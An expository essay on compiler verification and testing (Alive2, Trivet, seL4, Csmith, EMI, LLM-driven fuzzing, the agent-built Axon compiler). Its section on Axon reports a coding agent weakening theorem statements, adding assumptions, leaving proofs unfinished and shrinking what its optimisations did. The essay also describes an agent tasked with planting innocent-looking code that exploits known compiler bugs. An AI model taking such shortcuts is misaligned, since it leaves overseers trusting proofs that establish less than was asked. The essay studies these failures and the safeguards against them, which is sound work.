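One small optimisation shows why poison needs its own question. The instruction `select x, y, false` returns `y` if `x` is true and false otherwise. LLVM used to replace it with `and x, y`, which is true only if both are true. For ordinary values the two always agree. The table adds the poison cases, along with a corrected replacement that uses `freeze`, an instruction that turns poison into some arbitrary but fixed ordinary value:

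| x | y | select x, y, false | and x, y | and x, (freeze y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | y | y | y |
| false | true or false | false | false | false |
| true | poison | poison | poison | true or false |
| false | poison | false | **poison** | false |
| poison | any | poison | poison | poison |

In the fourth row, the source returns false and `and x, y` returns poison, so the solver reports `x = false, y = poison` as a counterexample. This can happen in a real program if `x` tests whether a sum is safe to calculate and `y` depends on the sum. The corrected version passes because it differs from the source only in the third row, where the source returns poison and the target may return anything.

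Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and checking only runs that fit within those copies. Optimisations that don't change loops need at least two copies, and one that processes 32 iterations at once may need 64. Alive2 misses any error that appears only in longer runs, but adding copies makes the solver run out of time or memory more often.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite, which has about 36,000 functions that test optimisations of the intermediate language. Alive2 reported 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail under such a tool. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 by the time of publication. LLVM had been passing these tests because each test compares the optimised code with the text its author expected, so a test can pass even when the expected code is wrong.

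Some of the violations exposed gaps in LLVM's English-language manual. `select` had at least five possible meanings when one of its inputs is poison, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which led to miscompilations in real use. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could tell which optimisations were wrong. Lopes and his co-authors contributed to eight corrections to the manual.

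Alive2 did less well on whole applications. On five programs, including the database SQLite, LLVM's optimisations produced about 24,000 changed functions. Alive2 proved about 22% of them correct and found 84 violations, most of them due to the `select` replacement. Over half of the functions used features it did not support, and the solver ran out of time or memory on most of the rest. Alive2 is also designed to avoid false alarms. It reports no error when a possible counterexample depends on a feature it only approximates, so the absence of an alarm does not mean it has proved the change correct.

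To estimate how many bugs Alive2 misses, its developers tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random, and it caught 29. It missed five of the other seven because of a simplifying assumption about memory, and the last two involved an infinite loop and a loop that needed about 65,000 iterations. The developers also found six bugs that could make Z3, the solver Alive2 uses, give a wrong answer. Alive2 has not itself been verified, so its results depend on the correctness of Z3 and of its own 23,000 lines of code.

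### Trivet: a language model writes the proof

Liao and colleagues built Trivet, published in September 2026, partly to overcome these limits. Trivet uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to write proofs in Lean. It accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms it, so the language model's mistakes can't make Trivet accept a wrong proof. The result still depends on Trivet's formal account of LLVM and on its translation of the two functions into Lean.

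For each optimisation, Trivet tries to prove it correct and to refute it at the same time. To prove it correct, an ordinary program writes the theorem and splits it into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise. The program proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the language model to fill. The model may not alter the theorem or the definitions of the two functions, which stops it from proving something easier. To refute it, the model proposes specific inputs as a counterexample, and an ordinary program turns them into a proof that the optimisation is wrong. The model gets up to five attempts.

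Trivet settled 147 of 148 optimisations, proving all 74 correct ones and refuting 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Without the prepared cases, the same model settled 121, and the average proof for a loop-free function cost $13.23, compared with $1.47 with them.

Some of these proofs go beyond what Alive2 can do. Alive2 checks an optimisation for one size of number at a time, such as 32 bits, while a single Trivet proof can cover every size. Trivet can also use induction to prove a loop correct for any number of iterations. In one example, it proved that a loop dividing by repeated subtraction gives the same result as a division instruction. Even for numbers of a fixed size, algebra can work when the solver takes too long. For example, dividing `x` by `y`, rounding down and multiplying by `y` never gives more than `x`. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, but Trivet did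 in under six minutes.

The 148 cases cover a narrow range. Half are generalised versions of the other half, so there are about 74 distinct optimisations. All of them use only whole numbers and don't access memory. The 28 cases with loops each replace a single simple loop with loop-free code. Liao and his co-authors also chose half of the loop-free, fixed-size cases because Alive2 was unlikely to finish them within its usual ten seconds. Alive2's score of 20 out of 30 on the correct ones therefore doesn't show how well it performs on typical code. On the easier half, it took less than a second per proof, while Trivet took about eight minutes.

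In the case Trivet failed to settle, the transformation replaces a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times with the multiplication `x * n`. This is correct for ordinary numbers, but if `n` is 0 and `x` is poison, the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The language model didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts. Leaving the case unresolved was the right result, because Trivet had found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

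### From C to the binary: seL4

Alive2 and Trivet both check changes within LLVM's intermediate language, but a processor runs machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends validation to the stage that produces code for 64-bit ARM processors. For one important program, the seL4 kernel, developers have checked the entire translation from C to the finished binary.

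The seL4 kernel's correctness proof covered its C code but not the compiler's translation of it. Besides the loss of speed, Colias Group (2025), a company that works on seL4, gives two reasons against using CompCert to close this gap. The seL4 and CompCert proofs use different logics and different formal definitions of C, so the theorem about the kernel does not connect with the theorem about the compiler.

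Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, kept GCC and checked its output. Their tools convert the C code and the binary into graphs in a common language. SMT solvers then prove that the graphs match, one short stretch of code at a time. According to *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), this check is automatic, whereas the proofs about the C code run to hundreds of thousands of lines, mostly written by hand. Because the check starts from the finished binary, it also covers the linker, which CompCert's proof leaves out.

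At GCC's first level of optimisation, the check succeeded for every function that the earlier proof covered, out of 9,500 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that it succeeded for many functions, but not all, at the second level. Like the earlier proof, Sewell and colleagues' work left out the kernel's assembly routines and some of the code that controls hardware. Their validator had an easier task than Necula's in one respect, because it had to succeed on only one program and its developers could work on each function it rejected. Trustworthy Systems later built similar tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

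### What the check needs from its object

To check a change, someone has to state how the new version should relate to the old one. If a developer moves an AI model to new hardware, the two versions should agree up to a rounding error. This is harder to check than the exact equality in Necula's equations. A solver can replace a value with an equal one anywhere in a program, but a small difference may grow in later calculations, so equivalence checkers for neural networks have to bound that growth. For retraining, nobody has fully stated how the new model should relate to the old one.

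The checker also has to be simpler than whatever made the change. A register allocation is hard to find but easy to check. No similarly short check is known for the billions of weights in a trained model, and training does not produce a certificate. A developer could use a second language model to judge the new one, but the judge would be about as complex as the model it judged and just as hard to verify. Trivet avoids this problem by using its language model only to propose proofs, which a small program can check.

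Finally, developers need a safe fallback when the check fails. A compiler can keep the unoptimised program, which is slower but still correct. An AI developer can keep the old model, but if the purpose of retraining was to remove a dangerous fault, the fault remains. How much is lost by falling back also depends on how often the check is inconclusive. If LLVM had kept only the changes that Alive2 could prove correct in the five applications, it would have discarded more than three quarters of them.

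## Testing compilers with random and stored programs

Most compilers have neither a correctness proof nor a validator, so their developers rely on tests. A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the result is right. An engineer can work out by hand what a ten-line program should print, but nobody can do that for a million programs of several thousand lines each. Software engineers call this difficulty the test oracle problem.

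### Comparing compilers with each other

A differential test compiles one program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. If the program has only one correct output, any disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one whose output differs from the rest is probably wrong. The test also works with a single compiler at two levels of optimisation.

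The comparison is meaningless if the program has more than one correct output. In *CSMITHEDGE*, Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson describe a C function that prints a message if `x*x < 0`. When `x` is 1,000,000, the multiplication overflows, which is undefined behaviour. With both GCC 7.5 and LLVM 11, the function prints the message when compiled without optimisation and prints nothing when compiled at higher optimisation levels, and neither result is a compiler error.

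*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. Where behaviour is unspecified, the compiler may choose between several options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. A Csmith program must never trigger undefined behaviour, and its output must not depend on unspecified behaviour.

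Csmith builds each program piece by piece. At every point it picks at random from the constructs that C's grammar allows there, using probabilities that its developers tuned by hand. It then checks the new piece, and if the piece might break a rule, Csmith discards it and tries again. For example, it won't add `p + func()` if `func` might change `p`, because the sum would depend on which part the compiler evaluates first. Csmith can't rule out every problem while writing the program, so it also adds run-time checks. Instead of dividing `a` by `b` directly, a Csmith program calls a small function that returns `a` if `b` is 0.

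When the program finishes, it combines the values of its global variables, except pointers, into one number called a checksum and prints it. A wrong value in any of these variables will very probably change the checksum, so a tester can compare two long computations by comparing two numbers. About 10% of Csmith's programs seem never to finish, and the tester stops these after a time limit.

Voting between compilers would fail if most of them made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw this happen, or even saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a program. They think this is because most bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's internal language, which differs greatly from one compiler to another. Voting would still miss a mistake that all the compilers shared.

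### What Csmith found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, making 1 the larger number. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until somebody fixes the bug. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find.

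The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the code that decides whether an optimisation is allowed. For example, a compiler can shorten "`x` equals 0 or `x` is less than `c`" to "`x` is less than `c`", but only if 0 is less than `c`. One version of LLVM did this when `c` was −3. Its safety check compared 0 and −3 as unsigned integers, which made −3 a very large positive number. The shortened test then gave the wrong answer when `x` was 0.

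GCC and LLVM already had large test suites that missed these bugs, and Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites are inadequate for quality control. They had expected Csmith to reach parts of the compilers that the existing tests never ran, but it reached little new code. GCC's own suite ran 75.13% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this only to 75.58%. This suggests that many of the bugs were in code the old tests did run, but not with the combination of features that made it fail. The share of code that a test suite runs is therefore a poor guide to how many bugs it would catch.

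Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through successive releases of GCC and LLVM. The share of programs that LLVM miscompiled rose from about 0.17% in version 2.2 to 7.5% in version 2.4, then fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. A new release can be much worse than the last. The later improvement came partly from LLVM's developers fixing bugs that Csmith found, so the final figure may not apply to other kinds of program.

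### CompCert under the same tests

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert extensively and found six bugs in its unproved front end that silently produced wrong code. One made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` evaluate to 0, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1 and the result should therefore be 1. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types where such mistakes occur.

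Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, but the assembler rejected them, so no wrong program resulted. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved middle end, the part that optimises the program, although it found such bugs in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in any part, after about six CPU-years of testing (the work one processor does in six years).

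The result agrees with Monniaux and Boulmé's later finding that CompCert's bugs lay outside the proved parts. CompCert may have fewer bugs than GCC or LLVM partly because it optimises less and is therefore simpler. But simplicity is not enough by itself, since TCC, a small compiler that does not optimise across statements, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM.

The result can't show that CompCert is free of bugs. Csmith's programs at the time had no floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the tests gave no evidence about how CompCert handled them. But testing can find mistakes in the models that CompCert's theorem relies on, as the PowerPC bugs show.

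### Editing code that never runs

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to test a compiler without comparing it with another. They run a program on some inputs, note which statements never run, and delete some of them. The edited program must give the same output as the original on those inputs. Programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I, even if they differ on other inputs.

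One of their examples begins with a program from GCC's own test suite. It stores the values 10, 20 and 30 in the fields `c`, `d` and `e` of a small structure `x`, and a function then checks them and calls `abort` if any is wrong. The values are right, so none of the `abort` calls ever runs, and two of them can go:

| Original | Edited |
|---|---|
| `if (x.c != 10) abort();` | `if (x.c != 10) ;` |
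| `if (x.d != 20) abort();` | `if (x.d != 20) abort();` |
| `if (x.e != 30) abort();` | `if (x.e != 30) ;` |

Clang, LLVM's C compiler, compiled the original correctly but miscompiled an edited version of this kind. The deletions had made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the main program. One optimisation then replaced accesses to the three one-byte fields with a single four-byte read. Another treated this read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the structure, and left out the instructions that set the fields.

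The edit works as a test because a compiler must produce code that is right for every input. It can't determine which statements will run, so it analyses the edited function as new code and may optimise it quite differently. Deleting statements that never run also can't introduce undefined behaviour into the test, so Le and his co-authors' tool can skip most of the work that Csmith does to avoid it. The tool has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith.

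In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 of which produced wrong code. Edited Csmith programs exposed nearly all of them, and none of the original programs had triggered a bug. The team also tested CompCert, though less heavily, and found no bugs in its proved parts.

Any method for generating tests eventually stops finding bugs, because developers fix the ones it can detect. In 2019 LLVM compiled a million Csmith programs overnight without a crash or a miscompilation. Even-Mendoza and colleagues then loosened some of Csmith's safety rules and used other tools to remove programs with undefined behaviour. They found seven new miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed.

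### From a failure to a stored test

A random program that exposes a bug may be thousands of lines long, and compiler developers will ignore a report based on it. The tester first has to reduce it, usually with a tool that repeatedly deletes or simplifies part of the program and keeps the change if the bug still appears. But a deletion may introduce undefined behaviour, for example by removing the line that gives a variable its first value. The program's outputs then still differ, but not because of a compiler bug. According to *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, this is almost certain to happen unless the tool checks for undefined behaviour.

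The reduced program then becomes a regression test. LLVM's testing guide describes these as small pieces of code that test one feature or trigger one bug. Developers usually add one when they find a bug, and they should run the whole collection before submitting any change. The tests are expected to always pass, so a single failure is enough to stop a change.

When something that used to work stops working, developers also want to know which change broke it. They can find out by binary search, which Git, the standard version-control tool, automates. The search starts with a good version and a later bad one, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats the process on the half that contains the breaking change. For a thousand changes, this takes about ten tests. Johnson (2002) notes in *How to Locate GCC Regressions* that the change found this way may only expose an older bug, but that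 identifying it still helps the person who has to fix the bug.

Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's developers, applied this routine to a C compiler written by the AI model Claude. In earlier tests by others, the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr used YARPGen, a newer generator, to find failures, reduced each one, and asked the coding agent Codex to fix the bug and add a regression test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then about 200,000 Csmith programs ran without a miscompilation.

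If one Csmith program in 67,000 still triggered a bug, a run of 200,000 independent programs would trigger no bugs only about one time in twenty. After such a run, the true rate is probably below one in 67,000, but only for programs like those Csmith generates. Regehr expects the compiler to have more bugs in parts of C that neither tool covers.

### Language models that write tests and look for bugs

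The first tools that used language models to write test programs for C compilers found no miscompilations. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* attributes this to programs that were too short and often invalid. An invalid program can make a compiler crash, but it can't show that the compiler translated something wrongly. Only 37% of the programs from one tool, Fuzz4All, were valid C, and its programs averaged 18 lines. It was also slow, producing about 16,000 valid programs a day, while Csmith can produce about a million overnight.

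LegoFuzz, the tool introduced in the same paper, uses the language model only in advance, to adapt functions from 146 open-source projects. It discards the invalid functions and records inputs on which each remaining one behaves properly. Ordinary code then combines these functions into programs that can run to tens of thousands of lines. LegoFuzz found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations.

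By 2026 AI agents could write the testing tools. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) had agents build a random tester for ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for its graphics processors. In three days the tester, whose code Lebar hadn't looked at, found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled. A week later the total was about 80, though some of these probably share a cause.

Lebar then asked agents to read LLVM's source code and report bugs. They reported one every four minutes in the part that generates code for AMD's graphics processors and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors, at a cost of more than $10,000 in a few hours. These reports are weaker evidence than failed tests, because a miscompiled program demonstrates a bug, while an agent reading code is sometimes wrong. Lebar had checked only about 30 of the reports. One of those was a serious bug that could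 occasionally corrupt data shared between threads, which random testing would have been unlikely to find.

### How often the bugs affect real programs

Random programs look very different from the code people write, so the bugs they expose may not matter. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. They compiled 309 packages from the Debian operating system, about 10 million lines of code, with and without each fix.

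Random testing had found 27 of the bugs, and 12 of these changed the compiled code of at least one package. The changes usually affected a tiny fraction of a package's functions, and they caused only one test failure across all the packages' own test suites. The other 18 bugs, which came from users and a verification tool, also caused one failure. The bugs from random testing therefore seem to matter at least as much as bugs people ran into while compiling real code, but neither kind often does visible harm. The tests could have missed some errors, but the researchers also examined a sample of the changes by hand and found that most would matter only in very unusual circumstances, if at all.

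In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) got a similar result for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran correctly. They compiled 13 existing programs with and without fixes for 48 known bugs. In 447 of the 552 program-and-bug combinations that compiled, the two compiled versions were identical. In the other 105, the two versions had the same code or behaved the same on every input tried.

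The researchers then asked an AI agent to trigger the bugs on purpose. The agent had to write changes that looked like ordinary improvements and were correct as source code, but that a faulty compiler would translate wrongly. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. In a photo editor, its change caused a request to lower an image's brightness by exactly 128 steps to leave the image unchanged, and the system would have proved this result valid. A reviewer who read only the source code would have found nothing wrong, because that code was correct. The low rate of accidental harm therefore does not protect against someone who knows about a bug and can contribute code.

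### Conditions for a meaningful test

These methods depend on each input having a single right answer, and Csmith's developers put most of their work into guaranteeing this. A language model asked to summarise an article can give many good answers, so a difference between two versions of the model isn't necessarily an error. Voting may also work less well, because models trained on much of the same text could share mistakes, which unrelated compilers apparently don't. Le and colleagues' method has no exact counterpart for language models, because a prompt has no statements that never run. A tester can delete a sentence that seems irrelevant, but has to rely on human judgement that the answer should stay the same.

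The runs also have to be repeatable. Reducing a failing program and searching for the compiler change that caused the failure both take many steps, and one misleading result can send either process in the wrong direction. A compiler usually gives the same output for the same files, but a language model on a busy server may give different answers to the same question, even with its randomness switched off. Tests of language model versions therefore often have to repeat each question and compare success rates.

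Finally, each run has to be cheap, because the remaining bugs may show up only once in many thousands of programs. Running that many tests is affordable for short questions to a small model but not for long tasks. When Tan and colleagues had an agent turn known LLVM bugs into Rust programs that trigger them, the median attempt took 1.3 hours and cost about $15. At that price, 200,000 attempts, the number of tests Regehr ran in one night, would cost about $3 million.

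## Proof and per-run checking compared, with an AI agent doing the work

Compiler developers usually choose between proving an optimisation correct and checking its results case by case, because doing both would mean doing the work for the same optimisation twice. Rinard, who proposed compiler certificates in 1999, compared the two methods in 2026 by having an AI agent do the work. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote in 34 days together with its Lean proofs. Rinard supervised the agent but did not read the proved code. A second study then used Axon to measure how much effort each method takes.

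### How Axon combines the two methods

Axon translates a small language modelled on Fortran into assembly code for ARM processors. The language has numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but programmers can't define their own procedures. The compiler has five stages:

| Stage | Task | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | turns text into a tree of expressions and commands | tests |
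| Flattener | breaks nested expressions into single operations | proof |
| Optimisations | rewrite these operations to run faster | a certificate for each rewrite, which a proved checker examines |
| Code generator | produces assembly instructions | proof |
| Printer | writes the instructions as text | tests |

When the checker rejects a certificate, only the optimisation is lost, as in Rinard's 1999 proposal, so at worst the user gets correct but unoptimised code. An early version of one optimisation, which moves constant assignments out of loops, assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop also sets the variable to a different constant. The checker rejected the optimisation in those loops and accepted it in the others, so the faulty version was still useful.

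Rinard chose proof for the flattener and code generator because the agent had to write them only once, and the proofs mostly cover the language's constructs one at a time. Optimisations change more often. The agent once suggested a new way to decide which variables to keep in registers, which made some compiled programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Writing it took a few minutes, and no proof had to change because the checker examines every allocation.

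About 31,000 of Axon's 38,000 lines state or prove theorems. The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while the optimisations total about 1,350 lines. On 24 small numerical programs, optimised code ran on average more than five times as fast as unoptimised code, but took 2.18 times as long as code from GNU's Fortran compiler at its second optimisation level.

### Three theorems

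Axon's main theorems cover the path from the tree to the assembly instructions:

- **Characterisation.** If Axon produces a compiled program, that program can only finish normally, stop because of a division by zero, stop because of an array access out of bounds, or run forever.
- **Refinement.** Whichever of these the compiled program does, the source program can do too. If it finishes normally, the variables and arrays that the programmer declared have the same final values.
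- **Totality.** If the source program is well formed, Axon produces a compiled program.

A program is well formed if, among other things, its types are consistent and it declares no variable twice.

A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the characterisation and refinement theorems, just as it would satisfy Leroy's definition of a verified compiler. This gap matters more when an agent writes the proofs, because the agent can easily avoid a difficult proof by making the compiler reject difficult programs. Rinard often got the agent past a theorem it couldn't prove by having it add a check earlier in the compiler. The totality theorem limits this tactic by requiring the compiler to accept every well-formed program.

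Totality also explains why Rinard did not use certificates for the whole compiler. A checker may reject a correct translation, and if it did so in the code generator, Axon would have no fallback.

The theorem still depends on the definition of "well formed". If somebody narrowed that definition until no program met it, totality would still hold, but it would be worthless.

### What each method cost

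Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, started from a version of Axon without optimisations and had Claude Code write three optimisations by each method. The first removes code that can never run. The second, which the agent added to the first, removes assignments whose values the program never reads. The third, constant propagation, replaces variables with their values where the compiler can work them out. Active time is the time the agent spent thinking or interacting with Rinard.

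| Work | Active time (hours:minutes) | New tokens (millions) | Lines of proof added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, certificates | 0:18 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, proof | 5:58 | 12.27 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Dead assignments, certificates | 1:05 | 1.86 | 0 | 7 |
| Dead assignments, proof | 8:11 | 16.35 | 8,158 | 37 |
| Constant propagation, certificates | 1:10 | 1.75 | 0 | 15 |
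| Constant propagation, proof | 9:40 | 17.86 | 6,131 | 59 |
| Updates to the certificate checker | 3:55 | 7.04 | 791 | 24 |

Proof took 7.6 to 19.9 times as much active time as certificates and used 8.8 to 25 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). But the checker was too narrow at first and rejected some correct certificates, and extending it required extending its proof. Counting those updates reduces the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3.

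Even these lower ratios leave out the work of building the checker, which Axon already had. Its original proof was more than 4,500 lines long. Adding the 791 lines of updates gives about 5,300 lines, compared with about 18,600 for the three proved optimisations. The certificate method still needed less proof, but a team that wanted only one simple optimisation might do better to prove it directly.

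Neither method compiled faster overall. The certificate versions spent most of their time on checking. With checking included, the proved version of constant propagation was faster on 13 of the 24 test programs, and the proved removal of unreachable code and dead assignments was faster on 23. But the proved versions were slow on large programs. On the program that took longest to compile, proved constant propagation took about 4.1 seconds, while the certificate version took 0.43 seconds, including 0.40 for the check.

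The proved versions scaled badly because the agent had chosen simple methods that were easier to reason about, such as sweeping through the whole program repeatedly. When Rinard had it replace one of these sweeps in the dead-assignment analysis, the analysis became 137 times as fast on average, but the proof then needed more work.

One person supervised one agent on all this work, which covered a small language and three fairly simple optimisations. Rinard notes that another supervisor or agent could produce different results. The certificate version always came first, which may have made the proved version easier to write. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact ratios, because the certificate method avoids writing a new proof for each optimisation. Rinard expects a wider gap for harder optimisations such as register allocation, but the study did not test this.

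### When the proof was too hard

The agent often tried to deliver less than Rinard had asked for, almost always during difficult proofs. In the original Axon project it weakened theorems' conclusions, added assumptions, and left parts of proofs unfinished while explaining why this was acceptable. In the cost comparison it also reduced what the optimisations did. It first replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instructions instead of removing them. Its first proved version of the dead-assignment optimisation handled only three of nine kinds of assignment, and treated an assignment as dead only if nothing in the whole program read the variable. Rinard had to tell it to remove these limits.

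Suppose the aim is to prove that every variable has the right final value. An agent could make this easier in several ways, and Lean does not catch all of them:

| Shortcut | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | the agent marks the case for loops "sorry", Lean's word for a gap | Lean's warning, or a list of the axioms the proof uses |
| New axiom | the agent declares that loops behave correctly | the list of axioms |
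| Added assumption | "if the program has no loops, every variable is right" | comparing the statement with the one intended |
| Weaker conclusion | "every whole-number variable is right" | comparing the statement with the one intended |
| Reduced scope | the optimisation skips every program with a loop | testing whether it still improves programs |

Lean accepts the theorem with the added assumption and the one with the weaker conclusion because both are true, even though they establish less than the user wanted. Reduced scope is even harder to catch with a correctness theorem, because an optimisation that does nothing preserves every program's meaning.

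Rinard's account shows that these shortcuts happen, but not how often. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by contrast, reports that the company never caught Claude taking shortcuts while verifying the mathematics of its system VEIL. Where a mistake in the trusted base had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The two projects involved different tasks, so we can't tell from them which behaviour is more typical. In both, though, someone had to examine the theorem statements.

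One safeguard is to fix the statement to be proved before the agent starts, as Trivet does. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible rule, used over 1,595 agent sessions on a data-compression library. Agents wrote the proofs, but people controlled the specifications and approved any revisions to them. This rule would suit a project like Axon, whose theorems had to change as its language grew.

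Another safeguard is to give no credit for partial results. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build verified software, counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every part of the specification. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for proving the easy parts even though its code may violate a part it left unproved.

How much a human reader matters depends on the statement being proved. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and any mathematician can tell whether it is the right one. Axon's theorems depend on a roughly 200-line definition of the source language and a roughly 500-line model of the processor. Rinard looked through both and found them broadly plausible, but did not check them rigorously.

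Careful people also miss errors in specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. This suggests that one person's approval is weak evidence by itself, and that a second reader, or an agent told to look for mistakes, could help.

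### A reserved register

Testing found a fault in Axon that Rinard thinks a proof could easily have missed. The register allocator sometimes put values into x18, an ARM register that macOS reserves, so those values could be lost. The fault showed up when a test program gave a different result from its reference version.

Axon's machine model describes what the processor does with each instruction, and the processor treats x18 as an ordinary register. The rule against using x18 comes from the operating system, which the model leaves out. So a proof based on that model could be complete and the compiled program could still fail. Rinard added a check that stops the allocator from using x18 and two other registers that the linker needs.

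*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports more faults of this kind, found in July by comparing the machine model with the real processor. The test system generated short random sequences of instructions, ran each one in the model and on the machine, and compared the final register values. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a fault, but all of these faults came from a handful of causes. Some printed instructions always used the same register, whichever one the compiler had chosen.

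One fault was in the model, which compared floating-point numbers as if their stored bits were whole numbers. This reverses the order of negative numbers, so −2 counted as greater than −1. The proofs had still succeeded because Axon has an axiom that floating-point operations mean the same in the source language and in the model. The agent corrected the model, the printer and the affected proofs, and had to reword the axiom about comparisons. All five repairs to the model and printer, with a final check, cost $19.19 at published prices. Another 4,600 random sequences then ran without a fault.

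*Keel* (2026) describes the same division of labour for a proved certificate checker inside the Linux kernel. Random testing can't add to a proof, but it tests what the proof relies on. Keel handled 64 million altered certificates without crashing. The same tests found several bugs in an unproved checker for the same kind of certificate.

### From one compiler to 123 libraries

By the autumn of 2026, agents were writing proofs about larger programs. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, which translates parts of a program while it runs. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine, its specifications and its Lean proofs in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. A coordinating agent assigned groups of functions to other agents, usually about six at a time, and merged their work. Because an agent also wrote the specifications, they need to be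 read at least as carefully as Axon's.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

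Writing specifications for 123 libraries would have been a large job, so the project took them from existing tests. Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds random data to the library and checks for crashes. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the proof shows that the program finishes normally, without an illegal memory access or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes rather than on a random sample. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines of Rocq and needs essentially no human review, but people must review the harness and the exact theorem.

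The proof covers only the calls the harness makes, and another program may use the same library differently. The theorem could also hold for a decompression library that returns the wrong text without crashing, unless the harness tests for that mistake. *Pre-QED* questions whether fuzz harnesses make good specifications at all, since developers wrote them for testing. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs in a model of one type of processor.

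### Checking the product and checking the producer

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. Trivet relies on the same reasoning, which works as long as the theorem is the right one.

Axon's history shows that such a proof depends little on the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the compiler, and Opus 4.8 later repaired it. Replacing the model was a reasoning change, but nobody had to show that Opus 4.8 reasons as its predecessors did. Some of its repairs made the certificate checker accept more certificates, which would be dangerous if an untrusted agent did it to an unproved checker. Here the agent had to prove the altered checker correct again, and Lean checked the new proof as it had checked the old one.

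The proofs about Axon guarantee nothing about Claude's next piece of work. They also don't cover what an agent does while working, so an agent could delete a file or send private data to a website and still produce a correct compiler.

Rinard did collect some evidence about the agent itself. Because the same 24 programs had guided much of Axon's development, the agent could have written code that worked on those programs and little else. New random programs did expose many faults and rejected certificates, but after a few repairs, further random programs ran cleanly. This suggests that the agent had made isolated mistakes rather than tailored its code to the tests. This evidence comes from testing one agent on one project, and it is much weaker than what Lean provides about the compiler.

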